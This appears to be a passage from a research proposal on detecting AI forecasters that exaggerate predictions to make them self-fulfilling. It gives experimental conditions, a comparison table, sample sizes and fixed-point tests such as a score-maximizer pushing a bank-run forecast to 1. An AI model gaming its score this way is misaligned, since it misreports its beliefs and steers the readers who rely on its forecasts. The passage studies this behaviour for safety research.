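The readers could be simple programs with known response functions, so the researchers could calculate the probability of the event after any forecast. Each prompt would describe how the readers respond. Otherwise, a model might make a large error only because it didn't know this, as with the measles forecast.

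For each question, the researchers would randomly assign the model to one of four conditions:

- nobody will see the forecast before the outcome is recorded
- the simulated readers will see it
- the readers will see it, and the model will be graded on accuracy
- the readers will see it, and the prompt lists the expected score of each possible report

An honest forecast may change when people are going to read it, so the researchers need some questions where it stays the same. The election example is one such question if the candidate's chance of winning is 0.7 without a forecast and also 0.7 after a forecast of 0.7. The table shows what different predictors would report for that election and for the bank-run example, assuming the score-maximizer maximizes the quadratic score.

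| Predictor | Election, unseen | Election, seen | Bank run, unseen | Bank run, seen | Error after the bank forecast is seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence-aware, maximizing its score | 0.70 | 0.767 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.054 |
| Consequence-aware, reporting only what it believes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.042 |

The error after publication measures whether readers can rely on the forecast, but the election comparison is much better at distinguishing the score-maximizer from the counterfactual predictor. A model that is overconfident about every election would exaggerate even if nobody was going to read its forecast, so the researchers would look for extra exaggeration when readers see it. If individual forecasts typically varied by 10 percentage points, about 35 elections per condition would usually be enough to detect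 the predicted shift of 6.7 points. Detecting a shift of one point would take about 1,600 per condition.

The choice between fixed points needs a separate test. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.3 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.8 otherwise. Both 0.3 and 0.8 are then correct forecasts, and exaggerating either one worsens the score. A score-maximizer would choose 0.8, because its expected quadratic score is −0.16, compared with −0.21 for 0.3. In half of the questions the event would be harmful, such as a bank run, and in the other half it would be beneficial, such as a recovery. A model that steered away from harm would choose 0.3 for the harmful events and 0.8 for the beneficial ones, while a score-maximizer would choose 0.8 for both. To rule out a simple preference for high numbers, other questions would have fixed points at 0.2 and 0.7, where a score-maximizer would choose 0.2.

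If the weather-trained models exaggerated only when the prompt listed the scores, that would show they could follow an explicit incentive, but not that they would look for one on their own. If they exaggerated as soon as they knew people would read the forecast, and the original model did not, the weather training would be a likely cause. If the original model exaggerated equally, the tendency probably came from earlier training and the weather training did not remove it.

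The researchers could then choose among the weather-trained models by their accuracy on published forecasts, a selection method that Bengio and colleagues forbid, and repeat the test. Comparing these models with those chosen on weather alone would show how much steering the selection had added.
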